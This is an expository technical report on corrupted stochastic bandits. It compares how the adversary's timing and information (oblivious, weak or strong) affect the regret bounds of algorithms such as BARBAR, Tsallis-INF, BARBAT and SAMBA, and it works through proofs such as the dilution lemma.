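# When the Adversary Moves: Timing and Information in Corrupted Bandit Models

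## What is a corrupted bandit, and who moves when in each round?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice. A learner plays for T rounds and in each round picks one of K options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine. It receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed but unknown probability distribution and learns nothing about the arms it did not pick. For example, an advertising platform might choose one of several advertisements to show each visitor. The advertisements are the arms, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

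A corrupted bandit is a bandit problem in which an adversary may alter some of the rewards before the learner sees them. How well the learner can still find the good arms depends on how much the adversary may alter, and on whether the adversary must decide before the first round, during a round but before the learner picks its arm, or after the learner picks.

### The game without an adversary

Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the highest of these means. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is what the learner loses on average each time it plays a instead of the best arm. Regret adds up these losses over the whole game:

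Regret = Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t)), for t = 1 to T,

where a_t is the arm that the learner plays in round t. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. The aim is regret that grows much more slowly than that.

Two families of learner matter here. The first follows a fixed rule, so the same record of past rewards always leads to the same next arm. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's estimated mean and plays the arm with the highest total. Successive elimination, also known as active arm elimination, plays all remaining arms in turn. After n plays of an arm, its estimated mean is, with high probability, within a margin of roughly √(log T / n) of the true mean. The rule permanently discards an arm once its estimate falls below another arm's by more than the sum of their margins. An arm with gap Δ is therefore played roughly log T / Δ² times. Each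 play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log T / Δ in total.

The second family randomizes. EXP3, the standard example, keeps a probability for each arm, draws an arm from that distribution and shifts probability towards arms whose estimated rewards look good. It observes only the reward of the arm it drew, so it divides that reward by the probability of drawing that arm. This correction, called importance weighting, makes the estimates right on average. EXP3 doesn't assume that rewards come from fixed distributions, but its regret grows like √(KT), whereas the deterministic rules achieve logarithmic growth when the distributions are fixed. If T rises from one million to one hundred million, √T grows tenfold, while log T rises only from 13.8 to 18.4.

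### Corruption and its budget

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies a setting between stochastic and adversarial bandits, in which most rewards follow fixed distributions and an adversary tampers with a few. The clean reward r_t(a) is the reward of arm a in round t before any tampering. The corruption c_t(a) is the adversary's change to that reward, so a learner that plays a_t observes r_t(a_t) + c_t(a_t).

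Deterministic rules are fragile under such tampering because they make so many of their decisions early. Lykouris et al. point out that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds is enough to make active arm elimination discard the best arm, which the rule then never plays again. As an invented example, suppose one advertisement attracts clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 3%, a million visitors are to come, and the margin is exactly √(log T / n). Without corruption, the rule needs roughly 138,000 showings of each advertisement to tell them apart, and loses about 2,800 clicks in the process. Now suppose an adversary turns every early showing of the worse advertisement into a click and every early showing of the better one into a non-click. After 56 showings of each, the rule discards the better advertisement. The adversary has altered about 57 outcomes, nearly all of them fake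 clicks, and the platform goes on to lose some 20,000 real clicks. EXP3 resists this attack, but it cannot take advantage of the fact that nearly all of the data are uncorrupted.

An adversary that could alter everything would leave nothing to learn, so the models give it a budget. There are two ways to count what it has spent:

- C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)| counts only the corruption on the arms that the learner actually played.
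- C∞ = Σ_t max_a |c_t(a)| counts, in every round, the largest corruption on any arm, whether or not the learner played that arm.

C never exceeds C∞, the measure Lykouris and colleagues use. Their bounds grow with the budget, and some growth is unavoidable. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the adversary makes them look identical for the first C∞ rounds. The learner can do no better than guess during those rounds, so it loses C∞/2 on average.

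Lykouris and his co-authors compute regret from the altered rewards, while most later work, and everything below unless stated otherwise, computes it from the clean ones. The right choice depends on the application. Clean rewards suit click fraud, because a fake click earns the advertiser nothing. But if noise spoils a dinner, the diner really has a worse time, so the altered reward is the one to count. The choice hardly matters for bounds that already contain a term linear in the budget, because corruption changes the learner's total and the best arm's total by at most C∞ each, so the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C∞.

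### One round, three times

The game has the same five events under every adversary considered here. Only the adversary's step, in bold, changes position in the order.

The **oblivious adversary** fixes all corruptions before the first round:

1. **The adversary fixes c_t(a) for every round t and every arm a.**
2. The learner settles on its probabilities for round t.
3. Each arm generates its clean reward.
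4. The learner draws its arm a_t.
5. The learner observes r_t(a_t) + c_t(a_t).

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat until the game ends. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses nearly the same order. Its adversary must specify the corrupted rounds at the start, and in those rounds it sets the rewards before the learner chooses. The budget limits the number of corrupted rounds, regardless of how much the adversary alters the rewards.

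The **weak adversary** moves inside the round, as in the protocol of Lykouris and his co-authors:

1. The learner settles on its probabilities for round t.
2. Each arm generates its clean reward.
3. **The adversary, knowing all past rounds and the learner's current probabilities, fixes c_t(a) for every arm a.**
4. The learner draws its arm a_t.
5. The learner observes r_t(a_t) + c_t(a_t).

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduce this order to three steps. They state that the corruption may depend on the learner's past choices and on clean rewards up to and including the current round, but not on the current choice. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) still uses this order. Its adversary may know the learner's policy and the history but must commit before the learner's action is realized.

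The **strong adversary** waits. This is the protocol of Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, rearranged slightly to match the other two:

1. The learner settles on its probabilities for round t.
2. Each arm generates its clean reward.
3. The learner draws its arm a_t.
4. **The adversary, knowing all of the above, chooses c_t(a_t).**
5. The learner observes r_t(a_t) + c_t(a_t).

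In the original, only the arm the learner pulls generates a reward, and it does so after the pull. This makes no difference, because each arm's reward distribution is the same whether or not the learner pulls it.

The weak and strong protocols differ in the order of two adjacent steps, which matters only if the learner randomizes. An adversary that knows the learner's rule and the record of past rounds can predict the next arm chosen by UCB or successive elimination, so it knows as much at step 3 as at step 4. Lykouris and his co-authors give this predictability as the reason refinements of UCB do not help against an adaptive adversary.

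The order of moves determines whether the adversary sees past play and the learner's current action. The weak and strong adversaries see past play, but the oblivious one does not. Only the strong adversary knows the current action, at least when the learner randomizes. The order of moves does not determine whether the adversary sees the current clean reward, and papers that agree on the first two points differ on this one.

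Weak adversaries differ in what they see before they act. The adversary of Lykouris and his co-authors sees the current round's clean rewards for all K arms before it commits. In one respect, this is more than Wang's strong adversary sees, which learns the clean reward of only the played arm. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues let the corruption depend on earlier rounds but fix it before the current round's noise appears. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the adversary knows the learner's distribution over arms but not the chosen arm. It shifts an arm's expected reward, so there is no realized reward for it to see when it acts.

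Strong adversaries also differ in whether they see the reward before choosing the corruption. In the model of Wang and co-authors, the adversary sees both the arm and its reward. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) studies a learner that shows each user an ordered list of items and records the clicks. The adversary chooses its corruption after seeing the list but before the clicks happen, so it cannot save its budget for the cases in which a click really occurred.

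### The names, and why they mislead

Wang and co-authors take their terms from the older theory of online algorithms, where a "weak" adversary is oblivious, a "medium" one is adaptive but must commit first, and a "strong" one may commit last. Liu and co-authors have no separate name for the oblivious case and use "weak" and "strong" for the other two. This report uses Liu and co-authors' terms, as do Di and Gu (2026) in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "non-cheated" for an adversary that decides before it sees the learner's current action and "cheated" for one that decides after.

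The terms "corruption" and "attack" are more confusing. Wang and co-authors use "corruption" when the adversary moves before the draw and "attack" when it moves after, but few others follow this distinction. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use "corruption" throughout, although their adversary acts after seeing both the action and the stochastic reward. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), in which several learners share a budget for checking rewards, also uses "corruption" for an adversary whose choice may depend on the arm a learner has just picked.

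| Word in the source | Who uses it so | Name here |
|---|---|---|
| weak | Wang and colleagues | oblivious |
| weak | Liu and colleagues; Di and Gu | weak |
| medium | Wang and colleagues | weak |
| non-cheated | *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | weak |
| corruption | Lykouris and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | weak |
| corruption | He and colleagues; *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* | strong |
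| attack | Wang and colleagues | strong |
| cheated | *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | strong |
| strong | Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Di and Gu | strong |

Labels are therefore a poor guide, and a quick look at the protocol can also mislead. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) studies a bandit in which each action is a vector of features, the mean reward is a linear function of that vector, and the set of available actions changes from round to round. Di and Gu list the paper under weak corruption, even though in the fifth of each round's six steps the adversary observes the learner's action and returns a reward, which sounds like strong corruption.

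The listing is correct because in the third step the adversary sees the clean rewards of all available actions and chooses a corrupted reward function over the whole set, before the learner selects its action in the fourth. In the fifth step, the adversary only reads off the value that its function assigns to that action. Zhao and co-authors add that the adversary may be able to predict the learner's policy but, because the learner can randomize, may not know exactly which action it will take. They would not need this remark if the adversary could choose the corruption after seeing the action. They also measure the corruption by its largest value over the actions in each round, which is C∞ up to a constant scaling factor.

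He et al. read the protocol the same way and group it with those of Lykouris and Gupta. Their reading is not fully independent, since Gu is an author of all three papers on linear bandits, but the protocol leaves little room for another. He et al. call their own adversary "slightly different" from the earlier one, while Wang et al. call the corresponding pair of models "fundamentally different". The papers by Zhao and He have similar titles, but their regret bounds are for different adversaries.

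### Bots, reviews and roadworks

The motivating examples do not always fit the models. Lykouris and his co-authors begin with click fraud, in which automated programs pose as users of pay-per-click advertising. In their example, a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain advertisement and then doesn't click, so that the advertisement seems unpopular and a competitor's gains. This bot doesn't fit their model because it sees the platform's action, the choice of advertisement, before it responds. If a different advertisement comes up, it can leave the reward alone and try again.

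That is the strong order of moves, but the paper uses the example to introduce the weak one. Gupta and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also use click fraud to motivate weak adversaries. The bot has less information about past play and clean rewards than the models assume. It knows past play only from the pages it has loaded itself, and it has no clean reward to observe because no genuine visitor made the search. The ranking model, in which the adversary sees the list but not the clicks, describes the bot somewhat better than either of the main protocols.

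Roadworks are a cleaner case. Lykouris and his co-authors imagine a platform that recommends restaurants, and construction next door that makes one of them less pleasant for a while. The contractor schedules the work without considering the platform's past recommendations or where it sent diners tonight. This corruption is oblivious and involves no malice. It affects the restaurant every evening until the work ends, even when the platform recommends somewhere else.

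Fake reviews by competitors, another of their examples, could fit any of these adversary types. A rival who buys a fixed number of bad reviews for March is oblivious. A rival who watches the rankings and buys more whenever the restaurant climbs is a weak adversary, because the corruption depends on past play. An account that asks the platform for a recommendation, then pans the restaurant it receives if that is the target, chooses its corruption after seeing the action.

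A defender of the weak model could reply that the click bot's owner also commits in advance, to a rule for what to do with each advertisement that might appear. This reply has some merit, because such a rule is just a corruption function c_t(a), and Liu and colleagues show that timing then becomes a question of whether planned corruption counts against the budget on a page where the targeted advertisement never appeared.

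## Why does choosing arms at random protect the learner from an adversary that must move first?

Successive elimination dropped the better advertisement after about 57 altered outcomes, partly because it decides early and never reconsiders. It was also vulnerable because the adversary could predict which advertisement the platform would show next and never wasted an alteration on any other.

If the adversary can predict the learner's next arm, having to commit before the draw is no disadvantage. It sets c_t(a) = 0 for every arm except the one the learner will choose, so all the corruption enters the learner's data and C equals C∞. The attack also needs little corruption. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) proves that UCB keeps its regret sublinear (growing more slowly than T) under any attack whose total contamination grows more slowly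 than log T. This guarantee is weak, since log T is only about 14 for a million rounds.

A deterministic learner can defend itself if it knows a bound on the corruption budget C. Lykouris and colleagues widen the confidence intervals in successive elimination by adding C/n to the margin of an arm with n plays. Even if the adversary used its whole budget on those plays, it could move the arm's average by at most C/n, so the best arm survives. However, a bad arm with gap Δ also stays in play until C/n has shrunk well below Δ. This takes about C/Δ plays, each adding Δ to the regret, so the arm adds regret of order C. Over K arms the total is of order KC, because the learner has to rule out, for each arm separately, that the entire budget went into that arm's few plays. Wang and colleagues show that this factor of K is unavoidable when the adversary sees the arm first, and that the added regret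 falls to order C∞ when the adversary must commit before the draw.

Choosing arms at random can protect the learner, but not every kind of randomness does. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB is perhaps easier to exploit than randomized rules such as ε-greedy, which plays a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise the arm with the best record. But ε-greedy is predictable in most rounds, and the paper's attack applies only to UCB, so the comparison is a guess. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm and plays the highest, is random in every round, but Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, constructed an environment in which it suffers almost linear regret. In that environment, the gaps between arms stay fixed while the general level of rewards moves up and down. Randomness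 helps when the learner knows the probability with which it draws each arm and corrects its estimates accordingly.

### The dilution lemma

The clearest account of the protection is a lemma by Gupta and colleagues. Take an epoch of N rounds in which the learner draws arm a with the same probability q every time, so that it expects n = qN plays of that arm. Let Y_t be 1 if it draws a in round t and 0 otherwise. At the end of the epoch it estimates the arm's mean as

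μ̂(a) = (1/n) Σ_t Y_t (r_t(a) + c_t(a)).

The learner divides by the expected number of plays rather than the actual number. This makes the formula a form of importance weighting, since it averages the observed reward divided by q over all N rounds, with zeros for the rounds in which the learner drew another arm.

The estimate splits into a clean part and a corrupted part. The clean part, (1/n) Σ Y_t r_t(a), has the ordinary sampling error of about 1/√n. The corrupted part is (1/n) Σ Y_t c_t(a), and each term in it can be written as

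Y_t c_t(a) = q c_t(a) + (Y_t − q) c_t(a).

Since q/n = 1/N, the first piece adds up to (1/N) Σ c_t(a), the corruption averaged over the whole epoch. The second piece is X_t = (Y_t − q) c_t(a). The adversary may know past play, the current clean rewards and q when it chooses c_t(a), but it must fix c_t(a) before the draw, so Y_t is still 1 with probability q. Given everything before the draw, the mean of X_t is therefore (q − q) c_t(a) = 0.

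A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and its running total behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The adversary, as the gambler, can raise its stakes after some outcomes and sit out after others, but no betting strategy makes the game favourable to it.

The winnings can still fluctuate, so the proof bounds their variance. A single corruption is at most 1 in size and the variance of Y_t is at most q, so X_t has variance at most q|c_t(a)|. A standard inequality for martingales (Freedman's) then limits the total fluctuation to about q Σ|c_t(a)| plus a logarithmic term. Dividing by n turns the q into 1/N once more. The result holds with probability at least 1 − β:

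|μ̂(a) − μ(a)| ≤ 2C_m/N + √(4 ln(4/β)/n).

Here C_m is the largest total corruption on any one arm during epoch m, and it never exceeds that epoch's share of C∞. The second term is, up to constants, the sampling error the learner would face without an adversary. The probability q cancels out of the corruption term, so a rarely played arm is as well protected against corruption as the one played most often.

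Suppose an epoch has N = 10,000 rounds and the learner draws an arm with probability q = 0.01 in each, so it expects to play the arm 100 times. If the adversary adds 1 to the arm's reward in 50 rounds of its choosing, the learner sees an average of 0.5 of those units. The resulting error is 0.5/100 = 0.005, the same as 50/10,000. The learner sees none of the units in about 61% of epochs and at most one in 91%. If it saw all 50, the error would be 50/100 = 0.5. To cause that much error without knowing the draws, the adversary would need about 5,000 units, one for every second round. Sampling error alone can be as large as 0.05 for 100 plays of a click-or-no-click reward, ten times the average error from the 50 units.

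Dilution does little for an arm that the learner plays nearly all the time, because nearly all the corruption aimed at it takes effect. But such an arm has close to N plays, so its error is still about C_m/N. C∞ counts only the largest corruption in each round, so the adversary can push the best arm down and all its rivals up by the same amount and have that amount counted once. This doesn't weaken the bound, which holds for each arm separately, so corruption can distort the difference between two arms by at most 4C_m/N.

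The argument fails if c_t(a) may depend on Y_t. Suppose the adversary corrupts by 1 exactly when the learner draws arm a, so that c_t(a) = Y_t. Then X_t = (1 − q)Y_t, which has mean q(1 − q) instead of zero. For a deterministic learner, q is always 0 or 1, so an adversary that knows the rule can corrupt arm a only in rounds where q = 1, and the corruption is not diluted. The oblivious adversary commits earlier than the weak one, so the lemma covers it too.

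### Randomizing over copies of the learner

Lykouris and colleagues had used the same martingale argument a year earlier, in a different construction. They first assume that the learner knows the budget C∞ and run two copies of successive elimination, each with its own record of rewards. In each round, the slow copy chooses the arm with probability 1/C∞, and the fast copy chooses it otherwise. The expected corruption entering the slow copy's record is then at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most ln(1/δ) + 3, which for δ = 0.01 is less than 8 units, whatever the budget. The adversary can still predict each copy's next arm, but it doesn't know which copy's record the reward will enter.

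Their main algorithm, the multi-layer active arm elimination race, removes the need to know the budget:

1. Set up about log₂ T layers. Each is a complete copy of successive elimination with its own estimates, play counts and list of discarded arms, and with a margin widened enough for a logarithmic amount of corruption.
2. In each round, draw layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Any leftover probability goes to layer 1.
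3. Among the arms that layer ℓ still keeps, play the one it has played least, and enter the reward in that layer's record only.
4. If two arms in layer ℓ now differ by more than the sum of their margins, discard the worse one in layer ℓ and in every layer with a lower number. This is a global elimination.
5. If the layer drawn has no arms left, play an arm from the lowest-numbered layer that still has some.

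With a million rounds there are about 20 layers. Suppose the corruption budget C∞ is 1,000. Layer 10 is chosen about once in 1,024 rounds, so roughly one unit of corruption reaches it, and it behaves almost as it would on clean data. Layer 1 handles at least half of all rounds, and corruption may make it discard the best arm within the first hundred rounds and settle on a bad one. It keeps playing the bad arm until layer 10 has played that arm on the order of log T/Δ² times, which is enough to discard it everywhere. Because layer 10 is chosen only about once every C∞ rounds, this takes on the order of C∞/Δ² rounds, ignoring logarithms. At a loss of Δ per round, the regret is of order C∞/Δ.

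There is a further factor K, because the slow layer has to divide its few plays among all the arms. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

Σ_{a≠a*} [(K C∞ log(KT/δ) + log T)/Δ(a)] × log(KT/δ),

where a* is the best arm. Corruption multiplies 1/Δ here, so if the gaps are small, even a few corrupted rounds inflate the guarantee a great deal.

### BARBAR: no arm is ever out

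Gupta and colleagues replaced this product by a sum. Their algorithm is BARBAR, whose name stands for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs and never eliminates anything:

1. Begin with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm.
2. At the start of epoch m, give each arm a target of n(a) = λ/(estimated gap)² plays, where λ is a logarithmic factor. The length N of the epoch is the sum of these targets.
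3. In every round of the epoch, draw arm a with probability n(a)/N.
4. At the end, estimate each arm's mean as its total observed reward divided by n(a). Subtract from each estimate a sixteenth of that arm's previous estimated gap, and take the highest result as the reference level.
5. The new estimated gap of an arm is the distance from the reference level down to its estimate, or 2^−m if that is larger. Carry the new gaps into the next epoch and throw away all other data.

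An arm that looks very bad, with an estimated gap near 1, still gets about λ plays in every epoch. If it looked bad only because of corruption, the new data will correct its estimate. Steps 2 and 3 also keep each arm's probability fixed throughout the epoch, as the dilution lemma requires.

The regret bound, again with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

K C∞ + Σ_{a≠a*} (log T/Δ(a)) × log((K/δ) log T).

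The corruption term is additive because the effect of old corruption shrinks faster than the epochs grow. Corruption in epoch s distorts the estimates by about C_s/N_s. In the analysis, the effect of that distortion on the estimated gaps shrinks by a factor of 8 with each later epoch, while the number of times the learner can play a misjudged arm grows only by a factor of 4. The damage therefore at least halves with each epoch, and over the rest of the game it adds up to a constant times C_s for each arm.

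For gaps of size √(K/T), the hardest case for clean data, BARBAR can tolerate a budget of order √(T/K) with essentially no loss. With ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 316 units. The earlier bound starts to deteriorate at a budget of order 1. These comparisons concern only growth rates, and the constants in the proof are large. For ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ = 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T) is about 12,300. The first epoch alone would take about 123,000 rounds, with every arm chosen uniformly at random.

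BARBAR's regret can actually include the factor K. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which one arm always gives reward 1 and the other K − 1 arms always give 0. After a few epochs, BARBAR plays the good arm in nearly all rounds. The adversary then uses its whole budget in one epoch to make the good arm give 0 as well. All arms then look identical, so they all get the maximum target, and the next epoch is longer by a factor of order K. Each of the other K − 1 arms gets on the order of C∞ plays, for a total regret of about (K − 1)C∞. Gupta and colleagues could not determine whether another algorithm can avoid this factor without further information. A learner that knows the budget can remove it by adding plays of the apparent best arm to each epoch until the epoch is long compared with C∞.

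### The damage that no learner can avoid

When regret is measured in clean rewards, the earlier example in which the adversary makes two arms look identical shows that regret of order C∞ is unavoidable. Gupta and colleagues add that this holds even if the learner knows the budget. Randomizing does not help because the observed rewards carry no information about which arm is better.

The matter is less simple if regret is measured on the altered rewards, because the learner then also collects whatever the adversary adds. Measured this way, EXP3's regret stays of order √T for a fixed number of arms, however large the adversary's budget. Lykouris and colleagues prove, with an argument for two arms, that no learner can have both this robustness and logarithmic regret on clean data.

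Suppose arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has mean 1/2, with no corruption. A learner with regret of at most c log T/Δ plays arm 1 at most c log T/Δ² times on average. A long section of the game can be divided into on the order of log T stretches, each running from some round C to round 3C, so in at least one of them the learner plays arm 1 only a constant number of times on average. Now suppose instead that arm 1 has mean 1/2 + Δ, but the adversary corrupts its rewards to make the mean appear to be 1/2 − Δ for exactly the first C rounds. After round C, only rewards from arm 1 could reveal the change, and the learner rarely plays that arm. With constant probability, it fails to detect the change during the stretch and loses about 2ΔC. Its gain over always playing arm 1 in the first C rounds, when arm 2 gave higher rewards, is at most about ΔC. The net loss is therefore proportional to C, and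 so to the adversary's budget.

The learner notices so late because it makes only the few exploratory plays that keep regret logarithmic on clean data. Slightly more exploration does not change much, since a second theorem in the paper gives a lower bound only slightly weaker than linear for learners whose clean regret grows like log^(1+α) T with α < 1.

### Successors to BARBAR

Several later algorithms get rid of the factor K on the corruption. The first is Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin, and it has no epochs. It keeps a running total L̂(a) of importance-weighted losses for each arm, where a loss is a reward turned upside down, and it recomputes all the probabilities in every round. Its update rule works out to

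w_t(a) = 1/(1 + η_t(L̂(a) + ν)/2)², with η_t = 4/√t,

where ν is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm with gap Δ trails the leader by about Δt after t rounds, so its probability is roughly 1/(4Δ²t). BARBAR's schedule has the same shape, since λ/Δ² plays in an epoch of length about t also mean a probability proportional to 1/(Δ²t). Both learners keep returning to bad arms at a rate that falls like 1/t, which adds up to about log T plays.

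The reliance on timing is the same as in the dilution lemma. An observed loss divided by w_t(a) is right on average only if the adversary fixed the loss before the draw. The rest of the proof is short. The blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* sets it out for clean data, and corruption adds one step. Let P be the expected regret in clean rewards, which is the sum of Δ(a)w_t(a) over all rounds and arms, and let R be the expected regret in altered rewards. The standard analysis for arbitrary rewards bounds R by a constant B times the sum of √(w_t(a)/t) over rounds and suboptimal arms. For each term,

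B√(w/t) ≤ ½Δw + ½B²/(tΔ).

Summing gives R ≤ ½P + ½B²L, where L is roughly Σ log T/Δ(a). Corruption can make P exceed R by at most 2C∞, so R ≤ 2C∞ + B²L. Splitting the terms less evenly improves this to order √(C∞L) for large budgets.

The square-root dependence on the budget is consistent with the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues because the two results measure different things. The lower bound concerns a loss that occurs with constant probability, while R is an average in which runs with negative regret offset runs with large positive regret. The difference disappears when regret is measured in clean rewards, since P ≤ R + 2C∞ and the total is again linear in C∞. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, sharpen the logarithmic factors and show that the bound reaches the worst-case √(KT) rate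 as the budget grows. If all gaps equal Δ, this happens at a budget of about ΔT, which is enough to hide the gap in every round. Both analyses assume a single best arm, but Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that the algorithm does not need this assumption.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) repairs BARBAR with an algorithm called BARBAT. The adversary in the K-arm example gains by stretching the next epoch, so BARBAT sets the epoch lengths in advance, each between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before. Arms get the same targets as in BARBAR, and the arm with the best record in the previous epoch receives all the remaining rounds. To hide the good arm for a whole epoch, the adversary now needs an amount of corruption equal to the epoch's length, and the learner's regret in the next epoch is at most 14/3 times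 that amount, however many arms there are.

Hu and Chen overstate their result when they present this as the answer to the open question about K. The regret bound for Tsallis-INF already had no factor K on the corruption term, and *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* credits two elimination-style algorithms from 2021 with removing it too. One of them, Xu and Li's CBARBAR, has a bound of nearly the same form as BARBAT's. BARBAT does have the advantage of not needing to know the horizon T or assume a unique best arm.

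SAMBA, the policy gradient algorithm in that paper, uses no epochs or running totals. It stores only each arm's current probability, which starts at 1/K. When it draws an arm other than the leader (the arm with the highest probability), it raises that arm's probability p by αp times the reward, where α is a fixed step size. When it draws the leader, it lowers every other arm's probability p by αp² times the reward, divided by the leader's probability. The leader gets the remaining probability. On average, the probability of each of the other arms changes by αp² times the difference between its mean reward and the leader's.

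An adversary that sees these probabilities but not the draw can shift the means by c in one round, but this alters the average change by at most 2αcp². While the best arm leads, the ordinary drift is at least αΔp² in the opposite direction, where Δ is now the smallest gap, and it undoes this effect within about 4c/Δ rounds. The next step depends only on the current probabilities, so the adversary has no older record to corrupt.

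The table gives the orders of the bounds in clean rewards, with Δ again the smallest gap.

| Learner | Source | Corruption term | Remaining terms | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer race | Lykouris and colleagues | K C∞ log²(KT/δ) Σ 1/Δ(a) | log T log(KT/δ) Σ 1/Δ(a) | none |
| BARBAR | Gupta and colleagues | K C∞ | log T log((K/δ) log T) Σ 1/Δ(a) | single best arm |
| Tsallis-INF | Zimmert and Seldin | C∞ | log T Σ 1/Δ(a) | single best arm |
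| BARBAT | Hu and Chen | C∞ | log T log(KT) Σ 1/Δ(a) + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ | none |
| SAMBA | *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* | C∞/Δ | K log T/Δ | single best arm; α below a threshold set by Δ |

SAMBA's term C∞/Δ matches the lower bound only if one treats the gap Δ as a constant. When Δ is 0.01, the term is a hundred times C∞. The condition on α is also awkward because its threshold depends on the gap, which the learner doesn't know.

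The simulations are more favourable to SAMBA. With ten arms, 100,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 3,000 spent in one block in the middle of the game, its average regret was 1,055, against 3,599 for BARBAR and 3,323 for a baseline of the mirror-descent type, the family to which Tsallis-INF belongs. In a separate timing test, that baseline took 1,733 seconds per run and SAMBA took 2.3, but much of the gap may come from the implementation, since a rule like Tsallis-INF's requires solving for only one number, ν, in each round. All four corruption schedules in the experiments (at the start, on alternate rounds, in the middle, and at random early rounds) are oblivious, meaning that they do not depend on what the learner does. The experiments therefore do not test SAMBA against the adversary in its theorem, which watches the probabilities and chooses when to corrupt the rewards.

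## Does it matter whether the adversary reacts to past play?

For the randomized learners described so far, regret grows with the budget at the same rate whether the adversary reacts to past play or fixes its schedule before the first round. Gupta and colleagues prove the dilution lemma by conditioning on everything that happened before the current draw. Given that history, a reactive adversary's corruption is a fixed number, as it would be if an oblivious adversary had chosen it before the game.

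An oblivious adversary can force regret of order C∞, because it can make two arms look identical for the first rounds without knowing the learner's play. With a fixed number of arms, BARBAR's guarantee against the weak adversary grows at the same rate. Even the attack that adds a factor of K to BARBAR's regret doesn't require reacting to past play. The epoch lengths in that example hardly vary, so the adversary can choose in advance which rounds to corrupt.

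Reaction does turn the total corruption into a random quantity. Suppose BARBAR faces ten arms, and the adversary spends 1,000 units if the learner's first draw is the best arm and nothing otherwise. BARBAR draws uniformly in its first epoch, so C∞ is 1,000 in a tenth of all runs and 0 in the rest. The bound of Gupta and colleagues holds for the realized value, which means that a run without an attack gets the guarantee of a clean game. To bound the average regret, they set δ = 1/T. The failing runs lose at most T each, so they add at most 1 to the average, and the bound becomes of order

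K E[C∞] + log²(KT) Σ_{a≠a*} 1/Δ(a).

In the example, E[C∞] is 100. A learner that relies on a known budget, such as successive elimination with widened confidence intervals, can't use this average. Its budget must cover the largest corruption in any run, here 1,000.

### When one draw covers many rounds

The argument requires the learner to make a fresh draw in every round. Suppose instead that a learner divides 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100, draws one arm at the start of each block, with probability 0.1 for each arm, and plays it until the block ends. The learner then plays arm a in about ten blocks, or 1,000 rounds.

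A weak adversary that wants to inflate arm a waits for the first pull of each block. If the learner pulls arm a, the adversary adds 1 to that arm's reward in the other 99 rounds. It still commits before each of those rounds, but it knows as much as a strong adversary would because the learner plays arm a with probability 1. It uses about 990 units of corruption, all of which reach the learner's data, and the estimate for arm a ends up 0.99 too high. If the learner instead drew an arm independently each round, with the same probability of choosing arm a, 990 units would shift the estimate by only about 0.1.

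An oblivious adversary must choose its corruptions before it sees the learner's draws. If it corrupts ten whole blocks, using 1,000 units of corruption, the learner gives arm a one of them on average, so the average error is again 0.1. Blocks still weaken the protection, because a single draw decides the arm for all 100 rounds in a block. There is a 7% chance that arm a gets three or more of the ten blocks, which makes the error at least 0.3. With a fresh draw each round, the error would rarely differ from 0.1 by more than 0.02 or 0.03.

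Reacting to past play helps the adversary to the extent that past play predicts the current action. BARBAR avoids this predictability by redrawing the arm each round. In episodic reinforcement learning, a learner that draws a whole plan at the start of an episode can leak information about its later actions through its earlier ones.

### Policy regret

A reactive adversary can also undermine the benchmark. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies bandits with no clean rewards. In each round the adversary sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every arm, which may depend on everything the learner has played. The function f_t(x_1, …, x_t) gives the loss in round t after the plays x_1, …, x_t.

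The usual regret compares the learner's total loss with that of a fixed arm y under the losses the adversary actually set. But the adversary set those losses in response to the learner's play, and might have set different ones if the learner had played y throughout. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that finds an arm to which the adversary always responds by setting every arm's loss to 1 in the next round. If the learner plays that arm forever, it suffers the maximum loss in almost every round, but so does every arm in the comparison, so the learner's regret stays constant.

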